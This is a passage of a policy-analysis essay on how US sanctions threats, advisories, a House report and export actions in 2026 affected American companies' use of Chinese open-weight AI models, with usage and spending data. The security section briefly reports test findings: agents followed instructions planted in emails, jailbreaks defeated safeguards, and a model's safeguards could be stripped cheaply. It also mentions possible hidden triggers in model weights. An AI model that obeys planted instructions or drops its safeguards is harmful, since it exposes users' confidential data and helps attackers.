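Accounts differ on why the plans failed. According to Axios, the pro-innovation officials who blocked the host-liability order also stopped the other three. But Reuters reported in June 2026 that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, and that the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026). The panel approved the additions in 2025, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). Both explanations may be true. To the extent that the second is true, a company can't predict a listing from a model's safety and would do better to follow the trade talks.

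### The threats of July 2026 and the retreat

The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the plans within a week. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation, training one model on another's answers. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that he called ordinary distillation vital to open innovation and objected only to the covert, large-scale kind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that in cases of theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

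The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a later New York Times report on the debate inside the government. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spent weeks discussing how far to intervene. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Industry officials expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September.

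These options would have affected companies differently. Americans generally can't do business with a sanctioned company, so sanctions on Moonshot would have ended its agreements with American hosts. The cloud ban would have done much the same. A bank running its own copy of K3 might have escaped both, if courts accepted Harrell's argument that a plain download is an exempt transfer of information.

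None of this happened, and a company that had ignored the threats in July would have lost nothing by August. If companies learn as Bernanke's investor does, each dropped plan makes them take the next threat less seriously. However, officials did follow through where the government was the customer. The Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies in June, and Homeland Security excluded DeepSeek. A compliance officer might reasonably conclude that Washington is quicker to act on its own systems than on private ones. One of Axios' sources described the real policy as a mixture of procurement rules, Entity List threats and public pressure on American users, which was "slower and more durable" than a ban.

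The threats may also have made companies better prepared to keep using Chinese models. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) advised businesses to keep an inventory of their models and a tested plan for replacing them. A company with such a plan has less reason to switch before a rule takes effect.

### The advisory on copying

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies say the companies got around American developers' regional restrictions by buying access through intermediaries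 known as "transfer stations". They also say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

The advisory recommends that American AI companies detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share intelligence with one another. It makes no recommendations for companies that only use Kimi or Qwen.

The warning could still reach such a company. Two days after publication, WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, posted a summary of it (WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory*, 2026). A utility's security officer could easily read a notice naming six Chinese developers as advice to avoid them, though the notice is about how they trained their models.

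Companies that use K3 could also face trade-secret claims, though it is doubtful that these would succeed. Under federal law, a company can be liable for using a trade secret if it had reason to know that somebody obtained it improperly, and an official warning would make it harder for a K3 user to claim ignorance. But an American developer would first have to persuade a court that the answers it sells to millions of customers contain a trade secret, and that K3's weights still contain that secret. The advisory may matter more as a step toward sanctions, since Bessent had tied them to this same conduct.

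The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. Those dates can't be right as written, because DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, GPT-5 came out that August and Sonnet 4.5 came out in September. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* accepts that the copying is serious but argues that it doesn't fully explain the Chinese developers' progress, because distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and their published research shows real innovation.

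### The House investigation

Since April, two House committees had been investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI models. The inquiry covered both downloaded models and models accessed through a developer's own service, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). The committees wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and in July to the delivery company DoorDash. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that all three had adopted Chinese models, and that they supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff.

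The result was a 50-page report on 20 November, "Beijing's AI Playbook". It makes twelve recommendations, which Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describe. The main ones are to:

- build up American open-weight models through a national initiative;
- set a standard for provenance and create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product;
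- bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver;
- bar them from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water;
- evaluate Chinese models systematically.

A committee report is not binding, but if Congress adopted the ban on contract work, civilian contractors would have to treat Kimi and Qwen as they now treat DeepSeek. The ban on infrastructure functions would go further, because it could cover a private utility with no federal contract. The bill of materials might affect the most companies, since many buyers can't currently tell when a product contains a derivative of a Chinese model. Suppliers that now have a financial reason to keep quiet about this would have to disclose it or lie to their customers.

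For now, the pressure comes mainly from the investigation. A company that adopts Qwen in 2027 knows that a committee may ask for its internal evaluations and then publish its name. In the part of the report that Bot Mutiny read, the chairmen don't accuse any of the three companies of breaking a law, but the publicity can still be unwelcome. The three are, unexpectedly, well-known technology companies rather than banks, utilities or hospitals. They have few regulators to fear, so they are close to the kind of company that Ball's mechanism doesn't affect. If companies like these drop Chinese models after the report, the cause would be embarrassment or fear of Congress, which is still a kind of regulatory risk, though Ball didn't rely on it.

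### Bills, and the newest action on the Entity List

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Rep. Gabe Evans (2026) introduced in late August, passed a House subcommittee on 1 September. It would place duties only on the Commerce Department, which would have to help American open models gain users. The department would also have to assess leading models from foreign adversaries on data protection, censorship, supply-chain security and safeguards against misuse, and publish the results.

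The bill would impose no obligations on private companies. But a compliance officer could cite a poor official assessment as a reason not to use a Chinese model, and a bank examiner could ask about it. A good assessment could instead encourage use. The bill also requires a public comparison of cost and performance with American open models, and judging by recent rankings, the Chinese models would win much of it.

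In April, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a harsher bill. It would have the government identify companies in China and Russia that copy American models and consider sanctioning them or adding them to the Entity List, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). The bill would affect American users only if a sanction followed.

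On 24 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, to the Entity List. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that the department suspected Apex and six companies affiliated with the data-centre firm Megaspeed, which it also listed, of diverting advanced AI chips to China. Exporters now need a licence to send these seven companies controlled technology, and the department will normally refuse one, according to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026). The listing doesn't cover Qwen or the parent company, so an American business that runs Qwen has no new duty, although software that screens suppliers may now flag the name Alibaba.

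Eight days earlier the department had issued a rule on remote access, the practice of using restricted chips in data centres abroad. Both measures make it harder for Chinese developers to train models but don't restrict which models American companies run. They may be a better guide to current policy than July's threats.

### Why supporters want companies to stop

The security argument combines several dangers that call for different remedies. The most relevant to a bank is that the model might harm the bank itself. TechRepublic reports that in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read. For example, an employee's assistant might read an email containing such instructions and forward confidential files.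 The House report also cites research showing that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive topics. These are good reasons for a company to avoid the tested models, or at least to limit the files and systems they can access.

Other findings concern criminal use of the models. The same institute found that a DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique to defeat its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. According to the House report, someone could remove most of the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for about $4,400. The chairmen's foreword, on the House Homeland Security Committee's website, describes break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These dangers are real, but an American insurer that stopped summarising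 claims with Qwen would not reduce them, because attackers would still have the model files.

Copying is a different kind of complaint, because its victims are the American developers. TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) quotes Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, calling illicit distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage". If American companies use the copies for free, avoiding them wouldn't directly reduce the Chinese developers' revenue. It would deny those developers users, prestige and later sales of paid services, but it would be a weaker deterrent than refusing to buy stolen goods.

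The chairmen's main argument is that the models would be costly to remove later. They compare the models to Chinese network equipment, which American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later spent $5 billion to replace it. They argue that models are harder to trace than equipment because companies can rename them and build them into other products. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money at the start.

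This argument is strong when a model is deeply embedded in a larger system, but weaker elsewhere. DoorDash, for example, told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. A general policy of early removal would burden every user to spare a few from a large burden. Requiring users to keep a replacement ready would be less burdensome and would still deal with most of the problem.

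### Who objects, and what they sell

David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on AI, wrote in July that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios' sources said that leading labs or their allies had approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. On 22 July the Little Tech Association sent the administration a letter in which 179 startups said that denying them foreign models would "function as a tax on intelligence".

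A second letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", followed two days later. Microsoft organised it, and by 2 August it had 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because they too can be breached or misused. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), a Washington think tank article that opposes both a ban and inaction, points out that the letter doesn't mention China. This omission made the letter easier to sign but left open whether companies should use Chinese models.

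OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first. The State of AI notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was glad to see support for open models but had not signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already told reporters that "having more models is a good thing", and he told Axios that he had not taken part in talks with the administration about banning Chinese open models. But the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because Brockman spoke for himself and about a ban, and a company can oppose a ban while asking for milder restrictions.

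Anthropic did not sign the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in a post on its website on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He asked for tighter limits on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

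Everyone in this dispute has money at stake:

- OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models and were preparing to sell shares to the public, so cheap rivals threaten their prices. Amodei's proposals on chips and distillation would also slow those rivals, whatever his reasons for making them.
- Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that open models could bring it new customers as OpenAI and Anthropic look for ways to depend on it less.
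- Microsoft and Amazon rent out the machines on which companies run open models.
- The startups buy models and want them cheap. Michele Catasta, the president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models "apply some price pressure".

OpenAI's signature therefore looks surprising, but the letter doesn't commit its signatories to anything. OpenAI also had a reason to dislike government control over releases, because it had to work closely with officials before launching GPT-5.6 Sol. Its signature is fairly good evidence that it didn't want to be seen supporting a ban, but only weak evidence of how it would view a slow build-up of regulatory risk.

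### What a security measure would look like

How a measure works is a better test of whether it is protectionist than who benefits from it, because a rule that helps OpenAI may also prevent a break-in. A genuine security measure should address a harm caused by the use it restricts. It should treat an American model with the same flaw in the same way, or explain why origin matters. It should also lift the restriction for a developer or user who fixes the problem.

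If an American startup published a model as easy to hijack as DeepSeek's, a security rule would keep both models out of a bank's payment system until each passed a security test. A protectionist rule would admit the American model immediately and exclude the Chinese one permanently.

| Proposal | Harm from the company's own use? | Same rule for American models? | Can anyone fix the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
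| Tests for all capable models | Depends on the tests | Yes | Yes |
| AI bill of materials | Yes, hidden dependence | Apparently | Yes, by disclosing the model |
| Public assessments under the Evans bill | Partly | Risks assessed only for foreign models | Yes |
| Ban in critical infrastructure | Yes | No | No |
| Ban in all federal contract work | Sometimes | No | Only through a waiver |
| Sanctions for copying | No, the harm is to developers | No | Yes, by ceasing to copy |

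The best defence of a rule based on origin is that tests can't rule out a hidden trigger in the weights, and a Chinese developer might have to insert one if its government insisted. That would justify keeping Chinese models out of a power station's controls even if they had passed every test. It is a much weaker reason to keep them out of a contractor's routine document summaries, where a trigger could do little damage. The proposed ban in high-risk infrastructure is therefore easier to defend on security grounds than the wider ban in contract work, although neither gives a developer a way to qualify its models for use.

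Sanctions for copying fail the first test, but they are not simply protectionist. Governments punish theft to protect the victim's business, and Amodei argues that copying also helps an authoritarian state get closer to the leading American models. Sanctions would become a problem if officials used a complaint about training methods to drive out models without evidence that those models were copied.

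Some of the House report's language supports the critics. The chairmen complain that Chinese developers offer models at prices Americans "struggle to match", which would be just as true if the models were perfectly safe. But their first group of recommendations is to build American open models, which would compete with the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that Sacks accuses of seeking protection. The report therefore looks more like a policy to favour American technology in general than one to protect those two companies, with a security case that is strong for some uses and weak for others.

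Ball's diffuse regulatory risk is the worst by this standard. If a company knows only that officials may disapprove, it has no condition to meet, even where its model does no harm. Under a written rule, it can test the model, move it to a safer server or ask for a waiver.

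## Usage and spending data around the events of 2026

Between July and November 2026, officials threatened Chinese developers with sanctions, accused them of copying American models, and published an order excluding DeepSeek from civilian agencies. If regulatory risk moves companies away from Chinese models, usage should have fallen, or at least grown more slowly, at some point in those months. None of the main data series clearly shows either. This is only weak evidence against Ball's claim, because he was talking about regulated enterprises, while the data mostly cover developers and technology companies.

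### What businesses pay for

Ramp issues corporate cards and pays bills for its customers, so it can see which AI suppliers they pay. Its data cover more than 70,000 businesses, according to *Top SaaS Vendors on Ramp (August 2026)* (Kharazian, 2026). Because a card payment doesn't show which model a business runs, Ramp counts the businesses that pay a model-serving platform, which sells access to many models, including open and Chinese ones. Among businesses that bought any AI, the share paying such a platform rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 5.8% in June (Ramp, *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*), 6.1% in July (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis*) and 6.4% in August (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*). The businesses paying such a platform in August made up 3.6% of all businesses in the data.

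Ramp calls this measure an "imperfect proxy", and it both overcounts and undercounts businesses that use open models. Some businesses use a platform only for closed models, so Ramp thinks the true share using open ones is lower. But a company that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines pays no platform, so the count leaves it out. It also leaves out most buyers of products built on derivatives. For example, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the legal software company Harvey built a model on K3. A law firm that uses that model would appear in Ramp's data as a customer of Harvey.

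In June, the median business paying these platforms spent $248 per employee on AI, compared with $10.59 for the median AI buyer. Of the businesses paying these platforms, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so most could replace a Chinese model by sending the same work to an American supplier they already pay. A company that can switch this easily, and has no contracts at stake, has little reason to respond to the threat of a rule before the rule arrives. Ramp's figure could therefore keep rising even if banks were reacting strongly to that threat.

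Menlo Ventures' yearly report on AI in companies, *2026* (2026), gives a better idea of how much work the models do. Menlo is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. For the report, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed almost 400 American decision-makers between 8 and 26 September. According to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), which gives the main results, open models' share of the tokens companies used rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4%. Chinese models accounted for 89% of that open-model spending, or about 3.6% of all spending on models.

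Use and spending moved in opposite directions because open models got cheaper. They cost about $0.13 per million tokens on average, against $0.70 for closed ones, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Spending is therefore a poor guide to whether companies are moving away from Chinese models. If companies halved the work they give these models, less than 2% of model spending would move.

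In Menlo's breakdown, Moonshot's Kimi models accounted for 61% of open-model spending and DeepSeek's for 15%. The sanctions on Moonshot that officials discussed in July would therefore have affected most of this spending, while the DeepSeek order concerns a much smaller part of it.

The survey began on the day the September advisory came out, so the answers mostly describe choices companies had made earlier, but they do cover the eighteen months in which several states banned DeepSeek and officials drafted wider measures. Menlo's 2025 survey had found that Chinese open models made up 1% of companies' model use, according to stateofai.pages.dev. If Chinese models handled even half of the open-model tokens in 2026, their share had grown to nearly 10%. The early bans didn't stop growth across American companies overall, though a group of banks could have avoided Chinese models without this showing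 in Menlo's totals.

### What developers run

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. The weekly token counts it publishes for each model are the most detailed public record of which models people use. In the week of 2 to 8 November, Chinese models handled 116 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, or 55%, according to 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026). They had then handled more tokens than American models for 28 weeks in a row, so the run began in the last week of April, before the June order, and continued through every event since.

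The size of the Chinese share is harder to follow over time, because the published figures don't agree:

- Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, reported a share of 61% in February.
- Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) put it at 52% in mid-April, up from 15% a year earlier, but counted only the nine largest developers.
- Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, writes that Chinese open models had only a "small fraction" until March and passed 50% after that.
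- Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, gave a figure of about 61% at the start of July, but only for the most used models.

With so much disagreement, the difference between 61% in July and 55% in November is not good evidence of a decline.

OpenRouter's traffic also comes from developers around the world, many of whom have no reason to care about American law. According to 岳, AI agents account for 80% of the tokens. Agents can work for hours without a person, so a few companies with busy agents can change the totals. OpenRouter is only a small part of the market. It handles 210 trillion tokens a week, or roughly 900 trillion a month, while Menlo estimates that open models alone handle about 2,900 trillion. A regulated bank would probably sign a contract with a host instead of buying through a marketplace.

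Data from Databricks, which sells data and AI software to companies, may better represent such customers. In its index, published on 16 November, open-weight models account for 30.9% of its enterprise tokens, up from 7.3% in July (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). The share more than quadrupled during months when officials were issuing threats and warnings. However, the figure combines models from all countries. Chinese models probably account for most of the growth if Databricks' customers choose as Menlo's respondents do, but a cautious bank could have contributed to it by adopting an American open model.

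### Downloads and scientific papers

Download counts should, in principle, include companies that run models on their own machines. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers for 15.8%, according to figures that besthub.dev's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* credits to Stanford University. These figures predate the events of 2026.

Even a monthly count would be hard to interpret. A bank needs only one download to serve thousands of employees, while an automated test system may fetch the same file every night. Regulatory risk might also increase downloads, because a company that expects the government to restrict K3 has a reason to save a copy now, even if it never uses it.

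Scientific papers are a better record of use because authors normally name the models they worked with. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles for the names of language models and used software to filter out papers that only mentioned one. This left about 157,000 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors had used a model in their research. Some of these compare many models, so papers that used a single family, such as GPT or Qwen, are the best guide to what researchers prefer. Among those papers, GPT's share fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026. Qwen's share reached 22.0%, and open-weight families, including Qwen, together reached 44.0%.

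Much of this growth came from China. After statistical adjustment, 37.1% of the 2026 papers with an author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Papers with no visible link used other open-weight models twice as often as Chinese ones, at 18.5%.

University researchers rarely have a regulator who might object to Qwen, and they can download it free, yet those outside China still mostly choose other models. Habit, language and the tools their colleagues use may all play a part. Such factors could also affect banks, so if a survey found that 9% of banks used Chinese models, it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap between banks and startups to regulation. The papers can't show a reaction to the events of 2026, because the sample ends in June and researchers often choose a model many months before they publish.

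Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that researchers at American companies refer to Chinese models fairly freely in their papers. But American patents and patent applications hardly ever mention Qwen or DeepSeek, though they often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude. Jin and colleagues suggest that legal review and compliance rules discourage companies from naming Chinese models in formal documents. If so, regulatory risk has changed what companies disclose, perhaps without changing which models they use. Delay may also explain some of the gap, because the patent office usually publishes an application 18 months after filing, and Qwen and DeepSeek became popular in America later than Llama and ChatGPT did.

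### The figures after each event

Each of the main events happened close to a new model or a price cut, which makes its own effect hard to see:

| Date in 2026 | Event | What else changed around then |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day |
| 22 July | Threats of sanctions, followed by reports of a possible cloud ban | Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July |
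| 8 September | Advisory accusing six Chinese developers of copying | OpenAI and Anthropic had recently cut prices |
| 20 October | DHS published the order against DeepSeek | New American and European open models, and a 90% price cut by Anthropic, earlier that month |

Growth in the share of AI buyers paying a model-serving platform did not visibly slow after the threats of July. The share had risen by about a quarter of a percentage point a month in the first half of the year, and it rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points in both July and August. But if the index covers about 70,000 businesses, of which 56% buy AI, a tenth of a point is only about 40 businesses, so a few dozen companies could have held back out of caution without a visible effect on these figures.

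K3 is a bigger problem for interpreting the July data because it caused both the threats and a wave of new demand. The first state bans also followed DeepSeek's rise. Governments tend to act when a Chinese model becomes popular, so simply comparing use before and after they act will usually make the effect of regulatory risk look smaller than it is.

By the time of the September advisory, companies may have thought that the danger had passed. Mozilla wrote that month in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The advisory named DeepSeek, but DeepSeek appeared twice on Ramp's list of trending software suppliers for September (Kharazian, 2026, *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*). This is surprising because the list reflects businesses paying the Chinese developer directly, and theory predicts that companies responding to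 the risk would give up direct accounts first. But the list ranks suppliers by growth rate, so a few new customers may have been enough to put DeepSeek on it.

The DeepSeek order had no visible effect on developers in general. According to 凤凰网, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter for the three weeks ending 8 November, starting with the week DHS published the order. The order binds only civilian agencies and their contractors, so most of OpenRouter's users did not have to respond to it. The ranking is some evidence against spillover to unregulated developers, but it doesn't show how contractors reacted. The House report of 20 November is too recent for any reaction to appear in these series.

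Price cuts could easily slow the adoption of Chinese models in a way that looks like caution about regulation. Ramp estimates that the average price businesses pay per million tokens fell by 41% between March and September, from $1.15 to $0.68. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) then reported a further fall of 21% in a single month. If closed models fell by 21% from Menlo's average of $0.70, to about $0.55, while open models stayed at $0.13, the saving from using an open model would shrink from $0.57 to $0.42 per million tokens, or by about a quarter. The bank in the earlier example, which would accept a 20% chance of a rule, would then accept only about 15%. It might drop its Chinese model that month even though the risk had not changed.

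### The June order as a test in reverse

In June 2026, the regulatory risk affected American models. If companies avoid a model whenever the government makes access to it uncertain, some would probably have switched to open or Chinese alternatives.

The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The government had reportedly heard from an American company that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking capabilities. Customers had little reason to expect the order, because the Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was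 not an export. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported at the end of June that OpenAI was also releasing GPT-5.6 in stages, after a White House request. On 1 July, TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026) described Fable 5 as still unavailable, while Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote that the government had reversed its decision. Ordinary customers were therefore without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

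Ramp's monthly figures show no flight from Anthropic:

| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI | AI buyers paying a model-serving platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41.0% | 39.6% | |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 5.8% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | 6.1% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | 6.4% |

Anthropic gained more customers in June, when the government shut off its two best models, than in either of the next two months. The share of businesses paying a model-serving platform grew at about its usual pace. These figures count paying businesses, not usage, so they would not show a company moving half its work to GLM-5.2 if it kept its Anthropic account.

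On OpenRouter, the combined share of tokens going to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% in June, according to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models*, which summarises a report by the news agency AFP. But Chinese models had overtaken American ones by the end of April, so much of the fall probably came before the order. Axios linked the June surge in Chinese models to companies' efforts to cut costs. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese models held the top five places on OpenRouter, and that companies had already been moving to cheaper Chinese models before K3 appeared.

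Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order taught foreign governments and businesses to treat American AI as a risk. The day after the order, GLM-5.2's developer advertised it as a model that customers anywhere could download and keep. Their argument is plausible, and Ramp's data would not show a shift abroad because they cover American businesses. But GLM-5.2's release is a confounder, since a strong new model at a low price would have attracted customers in any month.

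One reason for the weak reaction at home is that the order didn't cover Anthropic's other models, so a company that lost Fable 5 could move to Opus 4.8 under the same contract. Few companies may have depended on Fable 5 anyway. In the month after it returned, it made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. Ramp attributes the low share to the price, which was about twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some companies may also have hesitated to build on a model that had recently been unavailable, but the figures don't show how much each reason mattered.

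The more important difference for Ball's claim is that nobody faced a penalty for having used Fable 5. A bank lost the service for a few weeks but didn't have to pay a fine or satisfy an examiner. According to the theory, banks are cautious mainly because they could lose contracts or be fined. The June order tested only the fear of interruption, which seems to have had little effect on where American businesses spend their money. A threat to cut off Chinese models would probably have even less effect, unless companies also expected to be penalized for having used them.

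### Where the demand would go

If companies avoided Chinese models, most of the work would probably go to cheap closed models from American developers. Nearly all businesses that pay model-serving platforms already have an account with OpenAI or Anthropic, and both sell cheaper models alongside their best ones. Ramp found that these cheaper models were driving the growth in volume by September, partly because some companies had made them the default for all staff. In early October, Anthropic cut the price of its small Haiku model by 90% to match OpenAI's Luna, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*.

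Other American suppliers can also grow quickly when they offer a good price. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, increased its share of all businesses in Ramp's data from about 4% to 6.3% in October. That 2.2-point gain is more than half the share that model-serving platforms had reached by August.

The move could be worth much more to American developers than companies now spend on Chinese models. That spending is less than 4% of what companies spend on all models, but Chinese models do far more than 4% of the work. If they handle 89% of open-model tokens, the same as their share of open-model spending, they handle about 17% of all tokens. If all of that work moved to closed models at today's average closed price, the closed developers' sales of tokens to companies would rise by about a fifth. The real gain would be smaller, because companies would choose the cheaper closed models and would stop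 doing some jobs that were worth doing only at $0.13 per million tokens.

A company that needs to run the model on its own machines can't solve its problem this way. Until recently it had few good alternatives. Meta's Llama was the most popular American open model in Menlo's survey, but it had only 7% of open-model spending. Its share of single-family scientific papers fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026. In early October the French company Mistral announced Large 4, and the American company Reflection AI released its first flagship open model. Rike and Buchanan describe both as equal to the major Chinese models. If customers come to agree, they will give up much less by avoiding Chinese models, and the same regulatory risk will move more companies. Anyone who measures the effect of the DeepSeek order will also have to separate it from the effect of these two releases.

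So far the large cloud providers have moved towards Chinese models, although Ball worried that startups would go to less reputable hosts. Nolan, citing Reuters, reported in late August that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and wanted up to 30% of the revenue from hosting K3. In October the Chinese business news service Yicai, which also published *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* (吕, 2026), reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had become available on Amazon. Zhipu is on the Entity List and had been named in the September advisory, so the threats evidently had not deterred at least one of the largest hosts.

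If the large clouds withdrew, the change might be hard to see in usage data. OpenRouter can send requests for the same model to any of several hosts, so a startup might keep using K3 without noticing that an American host had dropped out. K3's weekly total would stay the same while the startup's data went to a company with weaker security. To detect this, researchers would need to know both the model and the host used for each request.

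### A comparison that would isolate the risk

Economists call the comparison of regulated and unregulated companies, before and after an event, difference-in-differences. If B is the share of banks using Chinese models and C is the share among unregulated companies, the estimated effect is

(B after − B before) − (C after − C before).

Suppose use of Chinese models rises from 4% to 5% among banks after an advisory, and from 6% to 9% among software companies. Banks gained two points less than software companies, so the estimate is that the advisory reduced use among banks by two points. A new model or a price cut affects both groups, so its effect should largely cancel out.

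The method assumes that banks would otherwise have followed the same path as the software companies, and the estimated effect depends on whether that means the same increase in percentage points or the same proportional growth. If both groups would have added three points, banks should have reached 7%, so the shortfall is two points. If both would have grown by half, banks should have reached 6%, so the shortfall is one point. Researchers can check which assumption fits better by looking at the months before the advisory. They should also choose companies that use AI for similar work. For example, a bank's customer service department is a better match for a retailer's than for a team of programmers at a startup.

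The DeepSeek order allows a second comparison because it names only one developer. Researchers could track the use of both DeepSeek and Kimi among civilian contractors and among companies with no federal work. If contractors dropped both models while other companies kept adopting Kimi, that would be spillover. The contractors' commercial work, which the order doesn't restrict, would be the best place to look for it. The baseline period would have to end in June, because agencies may have learned of the order then and told some suppliers long before DHS published it.

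Some of the data for such a study already exist. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis now publishes Ramp's adoption figures, and the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) discusses the kinds of business that buy AI. Finance is among the leading sectors in Ramp's data, but that category is too broad to identify supervised companies. Many of the heaviest spenders are venture-backed technology and finance companies, and a payments startup may have no bank examiner. Ramp knows its customers' names, so it could match them with public lists of supervised banks and federal contractors and publish only the totals.

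The sample could still be too small. If Ramp's data covered 500 supervised banks and 6% of them paid a model-serving platform, that would be 30 banks. A fall to 5% would mean that five had stopped, which could easily happen by chance. Large hosts would have better records, because they know who the customer is and which model it runs. They could also see whether a bank was keeping its old projects on a Chinese model but no longer starting new ones, which in theory is the first sign of moderate risk. Only the banks could report which models they run on their own machines.

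## What companies, their lawyers and surveys report

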